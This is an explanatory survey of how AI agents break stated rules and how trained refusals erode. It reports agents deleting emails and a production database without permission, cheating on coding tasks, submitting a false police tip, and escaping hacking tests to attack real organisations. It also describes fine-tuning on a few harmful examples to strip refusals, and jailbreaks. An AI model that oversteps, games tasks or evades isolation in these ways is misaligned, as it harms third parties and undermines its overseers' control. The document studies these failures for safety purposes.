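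One proposal for reducing triggering errors is to give a model only the rules that apply to the case. That would help, but the software that selects the rules can make the same mistake. If it fails to recognise a contractor as an outsider, the model won't receive the rule about outsiders.

### Rules that contradict habit

A rule is harder to follow when it contradicts what the model has learned to expect. Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026), in *Absurd World*, tested this with a made-up football shootout. Two teams take five shots each, and the model reads a commentary and names the winner. In some versions a team scores by missing the net, the lowest score wins, or the prize for a hit is ice cream instead of a point. The counting is equally simple every time. The 14 models gave these shares of correct answers:

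| Models | Ordinary game | Misses score | Lowest score wins | Hits earn ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five cheap models without reasoning | 98.8% | 95.6% | 99.2% | 98.8% |
| Seven expensive models without reasoning | 93.7% | 84.6% | 91.0% | 95.0% |
| Two reasoning models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Reversing which shots count caused more errors, while the ice cream made little difference. This suggests that the models struggled with the reversed scoring rather than with strangeness in general. But about half of the drop among the expensive models came from one model, Gemma 2 27B, which fell from 81 to 48 percent. Albright and colleagues also found that models were less certain when they answered wrongly, and concede that these errors could be due to chance rather than a tendency to revert to ordinary football.

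The reasoning models' perfect scores show that a model can follow a short, explicit rule that goes against habit. The models were less reliable when the prompt included three worked examples, scoring 99 percent on the ordinary game and 91 percent on the one where misses earn points. The researchers don't know why the models did worse with examples.

Sun and colleagues found a much larger effect when they gave models rules that put toxic texts in the wrong category. GPT-4o followed the false rule in only 8 percent of cases, although it scored nearly 100 percent when the rule was true. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the false rule every time. GPT-4o's rate of following the false rule rose to 68 percent when the prompt also contained two irrelevant rules, so the 8 percent may partly reflect the particular prompt. Still, a more capable model can be less likely to follow a rule that contradicts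 what it has learned.

A model's trained habits can also help it follow a rule. In Chen's tests, compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only six points for common safety rules, such as not deleting a live database. Models often refuse to break these safety rules even when the prompt doesn't include them. Compaction can't remove what a model learned in training, but training usually doesn't cover a company's own rules.

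### Rules that stand in the way of a goal

An agent may break a rule because doing so makes its goal easier to reach. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) tested 12 models in 40 simulated work settings where performance targets conflicted with ethical, legal or safety constraints. One version of each scenario directly instructed the agent to produce the result. The other only put it under pressure to meet a target, so any violation was more clearly the agent's own choice. Violation rates ranged from 0.0 to 62.8 percent and were at least 25 percent for most models. The model at 0.0 percent shows that such pressure does not make violations inevitable.

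In the programming tasks that Salle and colleagues used, an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Software tests compare the new program with the original. Copying the original's code would be an easy way to pass, so the instructions explicitly prohibit copying it, using the internet or wrapping the original program in new code.

Some agents cheated anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did so in most of its runs, even though the researchers had picked tasks on which cheating was less common than usual. The agents started cheating before the first compaction, while all three rules were still in the context window, so losing the rules cannot have caused them to start. The researchers suggest that cheating may even cause the loss of the rules, because an agent that is already cheating may have little reason to restate the rule against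 it in its summary.

In Chen's office tasks, by contrast, the models obeyed every rule that was in view. One likely reason is that refusing a single request barely set the agent back, whereas the programming agent had to give up an easy way to get its result. The experiments used different models, so this comparison is only suggestive. Waymo's software also ranked another goal above a rule when it drove past stopped school buses, but Waymo's engineers could find the conflict and change the software. A language model has no line of code that ranks the goal above the rule, so developers have to change the tendency by training the model or giving it different instructions.

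### What a model's own explanation is worth

When a user asks an agent why it broke a rule, the agent produces likely text from what is in its context window, as it does for all its output. The model has no record of the computation that led to the violation, even when its answer sounds like a confession, such as "I was careless and ignored your instruction." It can reread what it wrote and suggest a plausible reason, much as an outsider could.

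Sometimes an agent lacks the information to explain correctly why it broke a rule. An agent that deleted emails after compaction may have only a summary that describes deletion as its task. If the user asks why it acted without permission, it can quote the summary, but the summary omits the rule. If the user then repeats the rule, the agent may apologise for ignoring it, although the rule was not in its context window when it acted.

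Models also rarely mention that their instructions conflict. Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that pointed out a conflict or expressed doubt about it, and found them in at most 2.92 percent of the replies in which a model had followed one of two conflicting instructions. The search could have missed unusual wording, but the figure is so low that a model's failure to mention a conflict is poor evidence that there was none. In many of these trials, the order of the instructions affected which one the model followed, so an explanation based only on the instruction's merits would be incomplete.

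None of these experiments compared models' explanations of their violations with the known causes, so they do not show how often such explanations are right. They do show how to check one, which is to remove the supposed cause and see whether the behaviour changes. Chen did this with GLM-5.1, which broke the rules 60 percent of the time when the summary omitted them and never when he put them back. It also never broke them in a long session that still contained the rules, so length alone was not the cause.

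An investigator needs the full log, including the text that compaction removed, to see which rules were in the context window when the agent acted. Asking a second model to judge what happened is not a safe substitute. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that grade other models' replies and found that they often preferred a reply that obeyed the user but broke the system prompt. On a group of short examples where such conflicts were frequent, most of the judges did significantly worse than random guessing.

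## What happened when AI agents under stated rules had access to real systems?

In February 2026 an agent broke almost the same rule as the one in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, this time with real emails. Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to sort her email. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox. Then she connected it to her larger main inbox, and it deleted more than 200 emails without asking.

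Yue could not stop the agent from her phone. Krebs on Security (2026) describes her screenshots, which show her ordering it to stop and pleading with it while it carried on. She had to run to the Mac mini that hosted it. Her messages were also stated rules, sent to a model that had already broken one. Shutting a program down at the computer works whether or not the model follows its instructions.

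LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure came during compaction of the large inbox. Her instruction had therefore probably dropped out of the context window. If the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, the agent's weeks of good behaviour did not show how it would behave under the condition that caused the failure. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised that it would not happen again. That promise offers little assurance, because the next compaction could remove it too.

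The press accounts are based on Yue's own posts and screenshots. She had little reason to invent a story that made her, a safety director, look careless, and Fortune (2026) treats it as an embarrassment for her. Some coverage exaggerated the damage. LatestLY's headline says the agent deleted her "entire inbox", but the article says it deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

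In April 2026 a coding agent did far more damage in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The startup's founder, Jeremy Crane, says the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a practice copy of the company's system, when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. It then sent a single request to the hosting provider, Railway, that deleted the production database, which holds the live records, and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

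The rule quoted in this case forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. The agent deleted the database through Railway's interface. Read literally, the rule did not cover this. Most people would realise that someone who forbids wiping the code's history would also object to wiping the customers' records, but seeing this requires applying the rule's purpose to a different kind of act.

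The agent went beyond its task. Crane said it had no permission to delete the data, according to Information Age. The case is good evidence that agents overstep, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but weaker evidence that they break explicit prohibitions. A rule against deleting any data without approval would have covered this deletion, but nobody can know whether the agent would have followed it.

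Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, and PC Gamer quotes its answer in a headline: "I violated every principle I was given." The answer is doubtful even as an account of which rules the agent broke, since at least the git rule did not clearly apply.

Press accounts differ on how much PocketOS lost. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that months of data were wiped out, whereas PC Gamer says the story ended well thanks to Railway's help. Accounts also differ on where the agent was working. Crane says the task was in staging, the practice copy of the system, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* says PocketOS was running the agent against live infrastructure with production-level access. Both could be true if the agent was assigned to staging but had credentials that also worked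 on the live system.

Most of the details come from a long post in which Crane blamed "systemic failures" at his suppliers. He may well be right, but he had a reason to focus on their mistakes rather than on how his own company had set up the agent. Railway's part in the recovery supports his claim that the deletion happened but does not confirm his account of what the agent had been told.

### Forms on real websites

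On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed incidents from its own tests and everyday work. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: models ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed restricted data, and got around limits in a web tool. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

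The case that drew the most attention began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and performing them. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, was about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect.

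Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes the company's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The model left the name and contact fields blank, which fits the rule on personal data. The word "destructive" is vague. It could cover a false murder tip, which could waste detectives' time or direct them towards an innocent person, but a model used to computer work may well connect the word with deleting things. A plain rule against submitting forms would have removed the doubt.

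The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police* calls the model "rogue", which seems too strong. Based on the log, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company says further analysis may change its view.

The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The police have not explained why. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police then found the tip in their own records, so the evidence is better than in the cases of Yue and PocketOS.

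In a separate evaluation, Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 a much clearer rule, which was to stop before the final submission of a form. According to Search Engine Journal, the model submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page. The rule plainly covered the act, but the model did not recognise which click was the last one. People make this mistake too, since some websites show a page for checking the details and others do not. An agent on an unfamiliar site may be unable to tell which kind it is using until it has pressed the button, so it could only follow the rule by stopping earlier than it thinks necessary.

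An unreleased research model also submitted a real government form. It was supposed to use a practice copy, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), says a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission. This could describe either of these cases or a mixture of the two.

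The State Department later said that Claude had filed 19 incomplete visa applications in August, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude's unauthorised access to US voter data raises concerns*. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, gives the number as 20 and adds that the department did not process the applications. Anthropic's report omits the names of the affected organisations, so the applications are hard to match with a particular test.

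Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task as given. This fits both the research model whose practice form was missing and Claude Mythos 5, which obtained public data without paying the usual fee while an Anthropic researcher was using it. In what appears to be the same incident as the Mythos 5 one, a model working on a statistics project got vote totals from a Georgia dashboard. Anthropic says the model did not touch the state's voter registration system, although the Hindustan Times headline referred to "voter data".

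Persistence does not explain the false police tip, because the model faced no obstacle in that case. Training a model to give up sooner might prevent it from evading a fee, but it would not teach the model not to submit sample text to a murder inquiry. Anthropic is changing its training. It has also cut off live internet access for all internal evaluations, which should prevent both kinds of incident there.

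### Break-ins during security tests

The most serious incidents happened while developers were testing how well their agents could hack. In these tests, an agent is supposed to break into a practice target, so a success may differ from a crime only in which computer the agent attacks.

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test of this kind and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, published an independent investigation. OpenAI had isolated the test environment from the outside world and the agents from one another, but both limits failed. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

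METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. If so, they attacked an uninvolved company in order to do well on the test. The isolation should have contained the agents whatever they had been told about their scope, so the incident is stronger evidence about the weakness of that isolation than about how well agents keep stated rules.

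Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. This case is strong evidence because Hugging Face, OpenAI and an outside investigator all published accounts.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the logs of its own past hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which a Claude model reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the search covered 141,006 runs and found six that were affected.

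In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The original search had missed it because the AI agent doing the searching overlooked a set of logs from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic's staff came across the logs in August while gathering material for METR.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as was its normal practice at the time, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

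In one of the institute's tests, an agent wrote malicious code and created fake online identities to persuade a person to approve the code. Hindustan Times, citing the BBC, reports that Anthropic confirmed the agent was its own, and that researchers found no real-world harm. The agent seems unlikely to have gone out of bounds by mistake if it understood that the person was real. But an agent told that it is attacking a simulated network might assume that everyone it meets is part of the exercise.

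Anthropic's phrase "intended scope" means the scope the testers had in mind, which they may not have stated to the model. Internet access was on, so no technical barrier enforced that scope. AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on by default.

### Simulated attacks and a shelved model

AISI has also run tests in full simulation, where an agent can attack the wrong target without hurting anyone. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through software it relies on. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which screen for hacking and block it, were switched off, so the rates do not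 describe the product customers use.

It is unclear from these percentages whether the models broke a stated rule. If the testers had told them which targets were off limits, 29.2 percent is a very high violation rate for an explicit prohibition. If the models had to infer the limit from the task, the result is more comparable to the 19.2 percent overstepping rate that Zhang and colleagues measured.

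Astra, the newer model, completed out-of-scope attacks almost five times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, although it had done better in OpenAI's own test of attempts to get around a safeguard. Part of the difference may be skill, because this comparison counted completed attacks and a more capable model completes more of what it starts. To use invented figures, if both models tried an out-of-scope attack in 35 percent of runs, and Astra succeeded in five out of six attempts and Sol in one out of six, their rates would be about 29 and 6 percent, even though Astra was no more inclined than Sol to leave the scope.

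In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This evidence is second-hand, and "not reliably" could mean one failure in ten runs or one in a thousand. Still, OpenAI presumably took the results seriously, since a company does not lightly shelve a flagship product.

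OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes the company's tests of the next version, GPT-6.2. These include whether agents get around an explicit denial, attack infrastructure outside their task, take destructive actions or exceed their permissions. All of these had happened to real organisations within the year.

### How common are these failures?

One confirmed violation is enough to refute a claim that an agent will never break a certain rule, but it gives no violation rate. Only the security tests come with a count of runs:

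| Test | Model | What counted | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first review of past hacking tests | Several Claude models | Affected by a break-in to an organisation's real systems | 6 of 141,006 (0.004%) |
| AISI, internet on | Claude Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned action that affected real people or organisations | 9 of 43 (21%) |
| AISI, full simulation | GPT-6 Astra | Completed attack on out-of-scope targets | 29.2% |
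| AISI, full simulation | GPT-5.6 Sol | Completed attack on out-of-scope targets | 6.3% |

The rate in the AISI test with internet access is about 5,000 times the rate in Anthropic's review. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in what was counted and how much opportunity the models had. Anthropic included every run in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, and in many of those runs the model may have had no reason to try. Anthropic also counted only break-ins, while the AISI figure includes lesser actions. Because the AISI test was small, its result of nine out of 43 is compatible with a true rate of about 11 to 35 percent, if the runs were independent.

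Incidents reported without a count of runs are even harder to interpret, because they become known only if someone notices and publicises them. The false police tip went unnoticed for ten weeks and the January break-in for about seven months. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that METR keeps up to date, scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and on what it did to hide this. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree. In five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely.

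METR also reports that no agent in the catalogue effectively disabled its monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. This is encouraging, but a few agents could have succeeded and been missed, because an agent that erased the evidence would be unlikely to appear in the catalogue.

The number of disclosures rose sharply in the second half of 2026. In September alone, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour and apologised after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal. More capable agents and heavier use may both have contributed to the rise. But companies had also begun to search their logs, and a search of 141,006 runs will find incidents that they would otherwise have missed. The rise in disclosures therefore cannot show that agents were breaking rules more often per task.

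More complete reporting of incidents would help show how often agents break their rules. After Anthropic's October disclosure, a spokesman for the US Federal Trade Commission said that disclosing incidents immediately was "not optional" for AI companies. Companies would also have to publish how much their agents are used before anyone could calculate a violation rate.

Test results cannot simply stand in for the missing rates. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, where an agent on a long task runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests, although a common worry is that models behave better when they recognise a test.

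What a model believes a test is for may explain the gap between its behavior in tests and in real use. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its score substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the score in opposite directions. The gap was also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose. For example, an agent that thinks a test is about solving a problem by any means may ignore a warning that it would follow in real use.

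This gives some reason to think the AISI percentages are higher than the rates in ordinary use, even apart from the missing safeguards. But it is only one study, by a company with an interest in the answer, and it did not specifically examine hacking tests. OpenAI also reports that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use. A test may therefore help a customer choose between two agents but give a poor estimate of how often either would break a rule in real use.

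## Do trained prohibitions survive fine-tuning, updates and attack?

Anthropic is changing how it trains Claude after its October disclosures. A trained constraint cannot drop out of the context window as a written instruction can, but further training can alter it. Developers update their models several times a year, customers retrain some of them for their own purposes, and attackers look for requests the training did not cover.

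### How developers train a refusal

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two stages of training. In the first, the model learns from ideal responses written by people or existing models. Developers include refusals among these responses to teach a prohibition. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful, safe, liked by users and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written principles. People or another model can provide the scores. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model gives feedback based on written principles (*Alignment midtraining for animals*, 2026).

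When a model learns from examples, training adjusts its parameters to reduce −log p for each example, where p is the probability that the model gives to the desired reply. If p for a refusal rises from 0.01 to 0.99, −log p falls from about 4.6 to 0.01. Since p never reaches 1, training can make a refusal very likely but cannot guarantee it.

Later training changes the same parameters by the same formula, and nothing protects those that produce refusals. New examples that answer harmful requests undo the earlier training, and harmless examples can weaken it too. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) suggest that harmless examples may have this effect because the model forgets behaviour that the new examples do not include, or because training it to be helpful conflicts with training it to refuse.

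### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models, which means that they trained the finished models further on new examples. Anyone could download the weights (the parameters) of Llama 2 7B Chat. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo secret, so the researchers uploaded their examples through the company's interface. They then sent each model 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 rate the replies for harm. The share of replies with the worst rating changed as follows:

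| Examples used for fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 1.8% to 88.8% | 0.3% to 50.0% |
| 100 harmful | 1.8% to 91.8% | 0.3% to 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% to 31.8% | 0.3% to 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% to 23.9% | 0.6% to 12.1% |

The starting rates vary because the researchers used a different system prompt with each dataset. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 cents, and OpenAI's checks on uploaded data did not stop it. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them.

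Both models are long out of date, but newer open models have the same weakness. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of modification on 21 open models with up to about 8 billion parameters, and scored each model from 0 to 1 on how fully and convincingly it answered harmful requests. Every model, including five with extra defences against such changes, scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of modification, while losing no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of steps of harmful training, but according to a review cited there, the best result under outside testing is several hundred.

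*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a way of fine-tuning that keeps refusals almost intact, even when the training examples are harmful. This could help a company keep its model's refusals, but someone who wants to remove them can still use ordinary fine-tuning, after which attacks on Qwen2.5 7B succeeded 72 to 79 percent of the time.

Outsiders can fine-tune a model with secret weights only if the company lets them. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) names GPT-4.1 as the largest leading model that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's public interface. That was in June 2026, when OpenAI already had much newer models. Outsiders have had no chance to fine-tune those newer models, whose refusals may hold up no better under fine-tuning than GPT-3.5's did.

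### Harm that spreads from unrelated examples

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A model can therefore lose a prohibition even when none of the new training examples concern it.

The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6 percent of the time on 48 questions chosen before the experiment.

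Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models, comparing training on flawed code with training on secure code. In one test, models completed the sentence "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on flawed code. The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Three others showed it in only one.

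In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of harmful training data by fine-tuning eight open models on 13 datasets. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on topics outside the training data. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. A model that goes from misbehaving 20 percent of the time to 60 percent scores 0.5 (40 points out of a possible 80).

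Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models changed least, but this may not reflect better safety training. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers, so fine-tuning may have barely affected the relevant parts of the model. The other new model, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception.

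Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion parameters, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between misalignment and model size. The largest model Domingues and colleagues tested had 70 billion parameters, so their study could not have shown a threshold at 200 billion. They also used other kinds of training data, such as false financial advice, which may affect small models more than flawed code does.

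Researchers also disagree about how firmly the change takes hold. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data can reverse it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a similar quick recovery, but attributes most of the recovery to a difference in the length of the example answers. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. If so, a developer who repairs a model with a few good examples should not expect the repair to survive the next round of training.

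### Can earlier training protect a prohibition?

A model learns from a huge body of general text before it is trained to refuse requests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a 2025 finding that what a model learns at that stage is much harder to erase than what it learns in fine-tuning. Developers might therefore make prohibitions last longer by teaching them earlier, but two tests of this idea had disappointing results.

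*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose early training data differed in what it said about AI. The model trained on extra material about well-behaved AI misbehaved less at first, but all four still became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful data, such as bad medical advice.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used an invented world in which a model chooses ships for trading runs. They first trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter that sets rules for the choice. Then they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the highest profit led to the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2 percent) changed to favour profit over the charter, that rate fell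 to 13 percent.

The model could still reproduce the charter, and its stated preference was for rules over profit about as often as before. Asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

Early training also had only a partial effect when nothing contradicted it. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. The model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never been trained on text about the charter.

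An invented trading rule is probably easier to override than a refusal to help with weapons, because the refusal fits with much else the model has learned. Baines and colleagues also warn that AI companies may use better methods than the public ones they tested. But their result shows that a little contrary data can override a rule, and a company with thousands of training examples could easily include 2 percent that reward breaking one.

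### When the developer's own update changes the model

OpenAI made roughly this kind of mistake in April 2025, through its reward signals. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discourages such behavior, and nobody at the company had meant to change it.

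The update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. The Waymo update that sent cars past school buses also combined parts that had worked separately but failed together.

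The new version looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery, and the company went ahead. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday, from user feedback and its own monitoring. That night it edited the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

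Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to improve or worsen a model's behaviour. Grok's antisemitic comments in July 2025, for example, followed a change to its instructions.

OpenAI's own tests caught the weaker resistance to jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra's successors. The company had no test for flattery in 2025, which is probably why users experienced that problem for several days. It has since added such tests to its release process, and they should catch the fault if it recurs. But an update can weaken any trained constraint, including ones nobody has thought to test.

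### Deliberate attacks

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says the institute's testers broke the safeguards of every system they tried. In each case they found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works on many kinds of forbidden request. The answers they got were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

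However, the best-defended systems have become much harder to break. AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, with requests about biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert broke the first in ten minutes using a publicly known weakness, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack to break the second. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

Progress has been uneven. Basic, widely known jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and the testers usually found it easier to get forbidden answers on subjects other than biology. A model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well it resisted attack. AISI thinks the developer's effort matters most.

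These findings and the GPT-6 Astra system card, which reports that the model broke system-prompt rules in about one in 10,000 attempts, can both be true. The system card's rate is an average over many attempts, most of which may be poor, whereas AISI tests whether a skilled person can eventually find an attack that works. A universal jailbreak can be very rare among all possible attempts, but whoever finds one can use it repeatedly to get forbidden answers.

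AISI credits the improvement partly to new layers of defence around the model. These include classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers and block the forbidden ones. An attacker has to get past both the classifier and the model's training. But a classifier built for biology doesn't cover other subjects, and one that is weaker than the main model may miss a disguised request that the main model can interpret. Anyone running an open model can also switch the classifier off.

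Stricter defences also refuse more harmless requests. The clearest figures come from refusal training rather than classifiers. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), extra training on attacks cut the attack success rate against an 8-billion-parameter model from 11.5 percent to between 2.1 and 3.1 percent. The refusal rate for harmless requests that resembled attacks rose from about 20 percent to between 74 and 84 percent. Most users would notice a much smaller increase, because everyday requests rarely look like attacks. Novelists and security researchers might find the model close to useless, because their harmless requests look like attacks more often.

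Classifiers face the same trade-off, even with a low error rate, because harmful requests are rare. If a service receives ten million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful, a classifier that catches 95 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the rest would stop 950 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Making the classifier less strict would block fewer harmless requests but let more attacks through.

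### Altered road signs

Attackers can also make a self-driving car break a rule without touching its software. A printed patch on a stop sign may keep the car's perception system from recognising the sign. The coded rule to stop is unchanged, but the car doesn't apply it. As with a jailbreak, the attacker has found an input that the system's training did not prepare it for.

The original papers on attacks against traffic-sign recognition reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent in the laboratory, mostly against models built for research. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs also consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving.

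Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production car models from best-selling brands against attacks that hide traffic signs from their recognition systems. They tried 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. Two worked every time and the other 28 had no effect, so the overall success rate of 6.67 percent understates the risk for the two vulnerable combinations.

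One likely reason for the low rate is that the cars keep a detected sign and its location in memory until they have passed it. To hide the sign, an attack has to work every time the car could detect it. If an attack worked 90 percent of the time at any one moment and the car had 20 independent chances to see the sign, the attack would succeed only about 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰). This kind of memory would also have helped the Waymo car that lost sight of a police officer in Austin.

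The same memory makes it easier to fool a car with a fake sign, because the car needs to detect it only once. If a fake sign had 20 chances to fool the car and a 10 percent chance of success each time, it would work about 88 percent of the time. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested only hidden signs on the production cars, so the 6.67 percent may understate the danger from fake ones. They also tested driver-assistance features, not robotaxis, which can check signs against detailed maps.

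### Which changes trained constraints have survived

Trained constraints have held up best under careful fine-tuning on good examples. Domingues and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on the same prompts with proper answers in place of the harmful ones, and bad behaviour barely increased. But in 2023 Qi and colleagues found that harmless training weakened refusals, and *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) cites cases where about 100 harmless examples were enough to do so. The results may differ because of the models, the examples or how strongly the training changed the parameters, so a company should still test its model after fine-tuning.

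Stopping fine-tuning early can prevent lasting harm even when the training examples are poor. In five of the seven training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein saw emergent misalignment in open models, stopping earlier would have avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the new skill. Adding examples of refusals also helps, but less. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals with their 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave very harmful replies 23.0 percent of the time instead of 91.8 percent, still far above the 1.8 percent before fine-tuning.

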